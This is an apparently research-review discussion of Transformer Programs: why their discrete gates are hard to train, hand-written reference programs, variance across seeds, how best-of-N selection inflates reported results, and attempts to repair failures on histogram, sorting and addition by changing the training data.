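| Key gate reads | Value gate reads | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Position | the position of the end symbol |
| Token | Token | the end symbol |
| Position | Position | the same position number for every string |
| Position | Token | the symbol at one fixed position |

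The predicate matches the index of the end symbol, so a key gate that reads positions selects the position with that index instead of the end symbol. Only the first combination reveals the length. The last provides a weak clue, because the symbol at a fixed position has to appear somewhere in the answer. The other two carry almost no information about the string. A model that relies on the weak clue loses it if only one gate changes, and has to change both to improve. Soft gates can change together, so this doesn't prove that the model gets stuck, but it shows what a local minimum could look like.

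Feed-forward gates are easier to train than attention gates because the real-valued network behind them can adapt to whatever they read, including blends of variables. An attention gate has to fit a matching rule that makes sense for only one kind of variable.

The same reasoning may explain why the first head's predicate was easier to learn than the second's, even though both have 16 rows with 16 options each. Once the first head's gates are right, each row can improve independently. For example, when the row for the letter b selects the end symbol, the length is available at every position that holds a b.

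The second head's predicate rows depend on the table, which is also still being trained. The table's outputs are arbitrary labels, so 7 could mean "fetch from position 3" as long as row 7 of the predicate points to position 3. There are 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, ways to assign the labels. Nearly all of them would work, but the table and the predicate must use the same one. Moving a row toward one assignment doesn't help if the table is moving toward another. Setting the predicate by hand removes this problem because the table then only has to learn a fixed set of labels.

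In the fully random model, all these requirements apply at once. The second head has 64 × 16¹⁶ (about 1.2 × 10²¹) settings. Its gates get a useful gradient only if the table already produces sensible targets. The table needs the length from the first head, which learns to supply it only if later modules use it.

### Reference programs for other tasks

Lee and colleagues wrote reference programs by hand to extend the comparison to more tasks. The next table lists the size of these programs and the sequence accuracy of the best baseline they selected from 240 training runs per task. V is the number of different tokens, and n is the number of digits in each number to be added.

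| Task | Layers | Copying heads per layer | Counting heads per layer | Selected trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100.00% |
| Reverse | 2 | 1 | 0 | 99.79% |
| Sort | 3 | 0 | V | 100.00% |
| Dyck-1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 98.60% |
| Dyck-2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 95.75% |
| Most-frequent | 2 | V | V | 16.45% |
| Addition | n + 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.73% |

The sizes are sufficient for each task, but Lee and colleagues don't claim that they are the smallest possible.

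On the reverse task, training can miss the general solution even when the scores look excellent. The selected model had four layers with 16 heads each, far more than the two heads it needed, but it still turned the string 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. The reference program can't make this mistake because it reads the middle symbol from the middle position.

Carrying is the difficult part of addition. A column passes a 1 to the next column if its digits add up to 10 or more, and doesn't if they add up to 8 or less. If they add up to exactly 9, the outcome depends on the column to its right. In 58 + 47, the tens add up to 9, so the program has to process the units, which add up to 15, before it can determine whether the answer has a hundreds digit. The reference program gathers the digits, works out the state of each column, passes carries through n layers, and then combines them with the sums of the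 digits. Adding two-digit numbers takes four layers, and each further digit takes one more.

The selected addition model also had four layers, but its task differed from the one the reference program solves, so this isn't a clear case of training failing to find a program that the model can express. The reference program pads both numbers to n digits and always returns n + 1 digits, with a leading zero if necessary, while the trained models had to handle numbers of varying length and return the answer without padding.

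Better evidence comes from a model with the same number of layers, heads and feed-forward layers, which reached 58.48% when Lee and colleagues changed how often each combination of number lengths appeared in training. They also requested more examples and raised the cardinality from 13 to 16, which changed the architecture slightly. That change is unlikely to account for most of the 56-point gain, so the baseline probably fell well short of what its architecture could express.

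The reference program for most-frequent is less useful as evidence. It counts every value, finds where each one first occurs, and uses all these numbers, along with the output position, as inputs to a single lookup table. For inputs of length N with V possible values, the table has roughly N^V entries. That is about 262,000 for eight positions and six values, and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for sixteen positions and twelve values.

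Each feed-forward layer in Friedman and colleagues' models reads only two variables, but this table needs 13 for six values, so these models can't contain the reference program however they are trained. It may be possible to split the table into smaller steps, but until someone does, the low accuracy on this task could be due to the constraints, the training or both.

### Six layers for brackets

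Lee and colleagues' reference programs for Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 use six layers to track the balance of the brackets and match each closing bracket with its partner. The baseline models had at most four layers, so too little depth was a possible reason for their remaining errors. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained six-layer models with 16 heads and eight feed-forward layers per layer for 251 epochs. These are the sequence accuracies on 2,000 test strings:

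| Seed | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 13877 | 97.55% | 81.90% |
| 27983 | 97.20% | 91.70% |
| 47389 | 90.15% | 86.50% |
| 51229 | 96.05% | 84.40% |
| 56543 | 94.95% | 96.50% |
| Best smaller model | 98.60% | 95.75% |

Only one of the ten runs beat the best smaller model, by 0.75 points. The comparison favors the smaller models, because each of their scores is the best of many runs. But if six layers had made the reference solution easy to find, some runs should have solved the task, and none did. On Dyck-2, the best smaller model had only two layers.

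Greater depth also makes the search harder, because later gates have more variables to choose from. In a model of this width, the gates of a copying head have 5,832 possible settings in the second layer and 551,368 in the sixth.

These models may not have been able to express the reference programs. Lee and colleagues point out that having the same number of layers and heads as the program isn't enough, because the variables must also have enough values to represent the bracket balance, and the feed-forward layers must be able to read the right inputs. The experiment shows that training gained little from the extra depth. This is a weaker finding than the one for the reverse task, where the model can definitely express the solution.

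### Where expressive limits matter

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints reduce what the model can express. They cite theoretical work showing that transformers with hard attention can compute less than standard ones, and the one-to-one predicates make comparisons such as "less than" take more of the model's capacity. The reference programs also need more capacity as inputs get longer. With a fixed number of layers, the addition method works only up to a certain number of digits, and the ranking table soon becomes too large to store. Even with perfect optimization, longer inputs would require a bigger model or a better method.

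Expressive power and ease of training are also connected. When the categorical-only models missed a correct histogram program, this was an optimization failure by Friedman and colleagues' definition. But adding a more expressive module, the counting head, fixed the problem.

Researchers can also show that training missed a program only for tasks that someone can solve with a handwritten program. Nobody has a perfect program for named entity recognition to compare with the trained one, so errors on that task could come from the limits of what the model can express or from training's failure to find a better program.

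### Simple programs in ordinary transformers

Gradient descent can find simple programs when these constraints are absent. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* trains small GPT-2-style models in the usual way on inputs shorter than 50 tokens, tests them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens, and then tries to extract a short program from each. The method rewrites the model as an equivalent but very long program, deletes the parts that have little effect on its answers, and replaces the remaining matrices with simple rules where possible.

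When success is defined as 90% agreement with the model, the method recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which models generalized to longer inputs, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which they did. It failed for the three algorithmic tasks and three languages on which they didn't generalize. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce a simple program, or at least not one that this method can recover.

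Some of the programs are very short. The researchers trained a one-layer and a four-layer model to find the most frequent character in a string. The models' full translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and simplification reduced both to three. Training still found a simple method in the four-layer model, which had far more machinery than the task needed. An ordinary transformer also never has to make its choices discrete during training. The simplification starts from a model that already works and checks each deletion against it, while annealing has to turn blends into single options as the model is still learning.

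The results don't show that ordinary training finds programs that a Transformer Program could express, because the language of the extracted programs allows softmax averages, real-valued matrices and arbitrary functions at each position. In the sorting program, for example, each number's scores are highest for keys slightly larger than itself and fall off for larger ones, so the head can find the next number in order. A predicate row with a single match can't rank keys this way.

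The tasks also differ. One of the models learned to copy strings backwards, writing its answer one symbol at a time and using what it had already written. After writing a symbol, it finds that symbol in the original string and copies the one before it. This method works as long as no symbol repeats, and it doesn't require the string's length. On reverse, Friedman and colleagues' models produce the whole answer at once, so they have to calculate where each symbol comes from. This calculation makes the first head, the table and the second head depend closely on one another.

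For forward copying of strings without repeated symbols, the extracted program uses the same two steps that Friedman and colleagues' model learned for the letter-and-digit task, apart from special handling of separators. In this case, the constrained search found the program too.

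## Seeds, training data and which programs are found

Two training runs with the same architecture and settings can produce very different programs, one nearly perfect and the other wrong on most inputs. The difference may come from the seed, which fixes the random starting scores and the noise. The training examples also affect which program is found, and test accuracy often doesn't show whether a program's method is general.

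### Gradient noise and differences between runs

Gradient noise is randomness within a run. To measure it, researchers hold all the scores fixed, draw new Gumbel noise many times and record how much the gradient estimate changes. Seed spread is the difference in final accuracy between runs.

Gradient noise early in training can make results differ between seeds. In the earlier example, two gates must either both read the token variable or both read the position variable. Let a and b be the amounts by which the first and second gates' scores favor tokens over positions. With exact gradients and small steps, each gate moves toward the variable that the other favors, so a + b keeps its sign. Both gates end up reading tokens if the sum starts positive and positions if it starts negative.

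If a is 0.10 and b is −0.06, the sum is 0.04 and exact gradients lead to tokens. But a single step of Adam can change both a and b by about 0.1, so one misleading draw can make the sum negative and send both gates to positions. Once the temperature has fallen, the run is unlikely to switch back. Both outcomes are equally good here, but in a larger model a similar chance event could determine whether training finds a correct program or a poor one.

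Different seeds might still give different results with a less noisy gradient, because the runs would start from different scores and could get stuck at different settings. Noise may also sometimes help a run leave a bad setting. Researchers could separate the effects of noise and starting scores by repeating runs from the same starting scores with different noise, and from different starting scores with the same noise. Neither Friedman and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report such a comparison or the variance of their gradients, so nobody knows how much of the variation between seeds the noise causes.

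### A grid of 2,160 runs

The broadest evidence on seeds comes from the baseline grid of Lee and colleagues. It covers the seven benchmark tasks, addition, and addition with hints, where a letter before each digit marks its place in the number (9 + 99 becomes a9+a9b9). The models have one to four layers, each with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads and 2, 4 or 8 feed-forward layers. Training each of these 48 configurations with five seeds on each of the nine tasks gives 2,160 runs, which took an estimated 260 to 415 GPU hours, or 7 to 12 minutes per run.

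On some tasks, the seeds differed widely in sequence accuracy:

| Task | Lowest seed | Highest seed | Selected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 32.0% | 97.5% | 97.45% |
| Addition with hints | 24.0% | 39.7% | 39.66% |
| Most-frequent | 6.7% | 19.1% | 16.45% |

On plain addition, three of the five seeds scored zero. For most-frequent, Lee and colleagues selected the model by token accuracy, so its sequence accuracy is lower than that of the highest-scoring seed.

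The spread is much smaller on sorting. Five baseline sorting models, tested on every possible input, were right on 99.90% to 99.98% of them. But double histogram stayed unreliable even after training on a wider mix of counts, because four of the five seeds lost accuracy during annealing.

### What the best of five runs measures

Friedman and colleagues train five models of each size, choose the one with the best validation accuracy and report its accuracy on separate test data. This is a reasonable way to obtain and evaluate one good program, but it doesn't show what a typical run achieves. For example, if each run has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

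They also choose among eight model sizes, which makes 40 runs per task. Lee and colleagues choose from 240. The chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of runs:

| Chance that one run succeeds | 5 runs | 40 runs | 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 33% | 91% |
| 5% | 23% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table assumes that all runs are equally likely to succeed, which won't be true of models of different sizes. But it shows that a larger search can lead to a much better reported result without any change to the training method.

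Selecting the best run to report also makes methods hard to compare. Suppose two groups test the same method, each run has a 20% chance of success, and both groups report their best of five. There is a 44% chance that one group reports a success and the other a failure. If one group instead reports a single run and the other its best of five, the second group has an 83% chance of reporting the higher score, assuming no scores tie.

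### Conflicting results on double histogram

Researchers have reported very different token accuracies for double histogram:

| Study | Method | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Plain, best of five | 98.40% |
| Oosterlaar and colleagues | Plain, same size, best of five | 99.67% |
| Oosterlaar and colleagues | Plain, best size in a wider search | 99.99% |
| Sochirca and colleagues | Plain, same size as in 2023 | 64.11% |
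| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Plain baseline | 66.78% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Adaptive Transformer Programs | 91.81% |

The adaptive method scores 25 points above its own baseline but below the best-of-five results for the plain method. Selection among seeds could explain much of this conflict, since both reports that describe choosing the best of five have results above 98%, while Sochirca and colleagues describe no such selection. Lai-Dang and colleagues don't give a number of seeds for their search over model sizes.

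They also list 10,000 training examples instead of 16,000, and add weight decay and gradient clipping. The smaller training set alone probably doesn't explain the low baseline, because Sochirca and colleagues found no clear effect of dataset size.

The same students' results on this task were unstable. In two experiments with eight symbols, a maximum length of 16 and 20,000 examples, they got 81.74% and 70.97%. Both scores are higher than their 64.11% on shorter inputs, although longer inputs should make the task harder. The four studies disagree much more on this task, where seeds are known to matter, than on reverse and sort, where all four report at least 99.7% at the standard input size.

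A reliable comparison would train both methods with the same number of seeds and report every result. The 25-point gain may be real in Lai-Dang and colleagues' setup, but it doesn't show that their method is better than the best plain runs.

### Sorting by adding up clues

High accuracy also doesn't show which method a program uses. For example, in the small sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined, one head looks for a 1 early in the sequence and a 4 late in the sequence, instead of comparing tokens as the RASP solution does.

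How useful the head's clue is depends on the position. For random inputs of six digits from 0 to 4, the chances are:

| Output position | Digit the head looks for | Chance that this digit is the right answer, if the input contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% |

Finding a 4 determines the answer at position 6 but reveals very little about it at position 3. The classifier can't adjust its weights to the position, so the program has to correct for this with other information. In a sorting program, Friedman and colleagues also found a pair of heads that carries a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones.

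Adding up clues can also produce an exact method. Suppose four counting heads count the 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s in the input. From these counts, the classifier can work out C(v), the number of tokens no larger than v. At output position i, it can give answer 0 a score of 0 and calculate the other scores by

score(v) = score(v − 1) + i − C(v − 1) − ½

The score rises from one digit to the next as long as fewer than i tokens are smaller than the new digit, and then falls. The highest score therefore belongs to the digit that should be at position i. For the input 3, 1, 3, the scores are:

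| Output position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 3 |

Each score is a sum of weights for the position and the counts, so the linear classifier can represent it. The program fits in one layer with four counting heads. Oosterlaar and colleagues got perfect test accuracy on sorting with one layer of eight heads, four of them counting heads. They found this result unusual, but the construction shows that a model of that size can sort exactly. It is unknown whether their model uses this rule or many weaker clues.

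### Fixed positions and long programs

Many programs also seem to depend on fixed positions, judging by the variables their heads read. The shares that Friedman and colleagues report for three-layer programs imply that at least 62% of first-layer copying heads read the position variable as both query and key. Such a head copies from the same places in all strings of a given length, whatever tokens they contain. This minimum falls to 37% in the second layer and 12% in the third. Counting heads read positions less often, and tokens and the outputs of earlier modules more often.

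The best programs are also long, even after Friedman and colleagues shorten the code:

| Task | Lines before pruning | Lines after pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1,893 | 713 | 62% |
| Histogram | 324 | 160 | 51% |
| Double histogram | 1,309 | 423 | 68% |
| Sort | 1,503 | 635 | 58% |
| Most-frequent | 1,880 | 666 | 65% |
| Dyck-1 | 9,975 | 892 | 91% |
| Dyck-2 | 5,406 | 733 | 86% |

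The counts include the basic library functions. Pruning doesn't change a program's answers, so it keeps even heads that affect the answers only slightly. The pruned reverse program is still 713 lines long, although two heads and a lookup table are enough for the task.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* reports that, for ordinary transformers, pruning usually removes most of a program's code if the model works on longer inputs, but has little success otherwise. A Transformer Program that resists such pruning might likewise be a collection of clues for short inputs, but this would need a separate test. Lai-Dang and colleagues write that different random starts can also lead to programs that behave similarly but differ in length, though they don't report how much the length varies.

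### Whether extra heads provide extra chances

The trained models often have many more heads than a short solution needs. One hypothesis is that extra heads help because each has its own random starting scores and so its own chance of learning a useful step. A wide model would then resemble several small searches that share a classifier. For example, if each head independently had a 5% chance of learning the step, at least one would succeed in about 10% of runs with two heads and 34% of runs with eight.

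The heads are not really independent, because they are all trained on the same errors. Once one head has reduced an error, the others get a weaker signal to learn the same step. Extra heads also write extra variables, so the gates in later layers have more wrong variables they could select.

The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. Oosterlaar and colleagues report that more heads improved accuracy more often than not. They attribute this to the model being better able to attend to different features, but say overfitting is another possibility. On four of the seven tasks, their best model had more heads than the best one from 2023, but it beat their own run of the 2023 size by less than one point each time. They chose that best model from 240 runs instead of five, which could produce small gains even if the extra heads did nothing.

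As a counterexample, the best sorting program of Friedman and colleagues in the experiment without numerical variables reached 99.99% with only two heads per layer. A direct test would be to train models of several widths with many seeds and count how often at least one head carries out a known step, such as finding the end of the string.

### Adding large counts to histogram

Changing the architecture or the training examples can lead the search to a different program. The baseline histogram models failed on inputs where one symbol occurred six or seven times. Such inputs are rare. Of the 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven tokens from six symbols, 216 have a largest count of six and only 6 have a count of seven. If 16,000 training examples were sampled uniformly from these inputs, about ten would have a count of six, and there would be a 75% chance that none had a count of seven.

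Lee and colleagues therefore built 45% of the training examples around large counts. In 60% of these, all tokens were identical. In the rest, one value filled at least half the positions, and random values filled the others. These examples made up for the scarcity of sixes and supplied the answer label 7, which the classifier had lacked. They retrained the entire model with five seeds, and all five hard models were correct on all 335,922 inputs.

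Every seed succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a favorable one. Histogram is an easy case for this approach because a single counting head can already count correctly. The classifier mainly had to learn from the new examples how to turn large counts into answers.

### Failed repairs for sorting

The same idea worked poorly for sorting. One of the baseline programs turned six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Lee and colleagues tried six new mixtures of training examples with five seeds each, and tested every model on all 19,530 inputs of one to six tokens from five symbols. The table gives the number of inputs that each model got wrong:

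| Training data | Seed 13877 | Seed 27983 | Seed 47389 | Seed 51229 | Seed 56543 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original random examples | 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 45% large counts | 76 | 47 | 33 | 34 | 49 | 47.8 |
| 15% large counts | 262 | 85 | 62 | 31 | 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% large counts | 579 | 128 | 397 | 29 | 16 | 229.8 |
| 30% remaining failure types | 13 | 15 | 51 | 22 | 67 | 33.6 |
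| 30% added with coverage preserved | 68 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 15.0 |
| 50% added with coverage preserved | 1 | 22 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 11.6 |

The mixture with 45% large counts fixed all five inputs of six identical tokens for every seed, but caused more failures on other inputs. Lowering the share of large counts to 15% or 30% made the average worse. Another mixture targeted inputs of five or six tokens in which one value occurs three or four times and the others once. It also left every seed with failures, including some on inputs of identical tokens.

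Lee and colleagues suspected that repeated difficult examples had pushed other inputs out of the training set. Only 30 of the 19,530 inputs consist of a single repeated value, so there were few such examples to repeat. The team therefore kept a varied set of random examples without duplicates and added the difficult examples to it. When the difficult examples made up 30% of the training set, this method produced the only perfect model in the 30 repair runs.

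The average for that mixture is still higher than for the original data, but seed 13877 accounts for most of the increase. Three of the other four seeds improved and the fourth stayed the same. Preserving coverage may therefore help, although five seeds are too few to be confident. None of the five models with a share of 50% was perfect.

Sorting may be harder to repair than histogram because its programs add up many clues at every position, so new weights that correct the output for one kind of input can make it wrong for another. In histogram, each answer depends mainly on one count.

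### More varied examples for other tasks

For addition, Lee and colleagues changed how often numbers of each length appeared, making 25% of the problems sums of two one-digit numbers and 55% sums of two two-digit numbers, with the rest split evenly between the mixed cases. Sequence accuracy rose from 39.66% to 65.20% on addition with hints. On plain addition, it rose to 58.48%. Wider models with 24 heads per layer and different training lengths later reached 84.22% with hints and 76.30% without.

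These scores mostly measure performance on familiar problems. There are at most 12,100 ways to write two numbers of one or two digits, including those with leading zeros. Lee and colleagues requested 50,000 examples, allowed repeats and did not separate training inputs from test inputs, so many test problems must have appeared in training. The selected program without hints still got nearly a quarter of the test problems wrong.

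Oosterlaar and colleagues tested whether longer training inputs lead to more general programs. For most tasks they trained on lengths from 1 to n, with n between 10 and 40, and tested on lengths from n + 1 to n + 10. Training on a wider range of lengths usually improved the results on longer inputs. The models did well on histogram even with a small range, but on reverse they failed to learn even the longer training inputs.

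Position variables may explain part of this pattern. If no training input reaches position 15, the predicate row for that position receives no useful training, so a head that uses it will follow an arbitrary rule there. A counting head that compares tokens with tokens avoids this problem, which makes histogram the easiest task to extend to longer inputs.

### Errors that test accuracy hides

A random test can easily miss rare failures. The histogram model with 42 failures answers 99.99% of its possible inputs correctly. A random test set of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 78% of the time, and a test would need about 23,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The baseline sorting model with nine failures would get a perfect score on a random 2,000-input test 38% of the time.

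The sorting model with no failures was correct on all 19,530 inputs, and that result holds however many other runs failed. If someone instead picked the best of 30 models by testing a sample of inputs, its perfect score might be partly due to a lucky sample. The training recipe is unreliable, but one can still train repeatedly and keep a program that passes the complete test.

Individual failures also show what kind of mistake a program makes, which an accuracy score does not. The baseline sorter changed a 3 into a 1, so its output wasn't a rearrangement of its input. One Dyck-2 program correctly returned F at the first invalid bracket but then returned P at the next position, although an invalid string can't become valid again. The final addition program calculated 19 + 22 as 31, apparently missing the carry, and the one with hints gave 107 for 9 + 99.

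After all the training changes, Lee and colleagues had programs with no known failures for histogram, sorting and double histogram. The programs they selected for the other six tasks all had confirmed errors, including a reverse program with 99.79% sequence accuracy.

Complete checks are possible only for small sets of inputs. For double histogram, the formal verifier needed about 100 minutes for inputs of six tokens and a start symbol. With one more token, it hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the extracted program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors. The training data also included inputs of eight tokens, which neither check covered.
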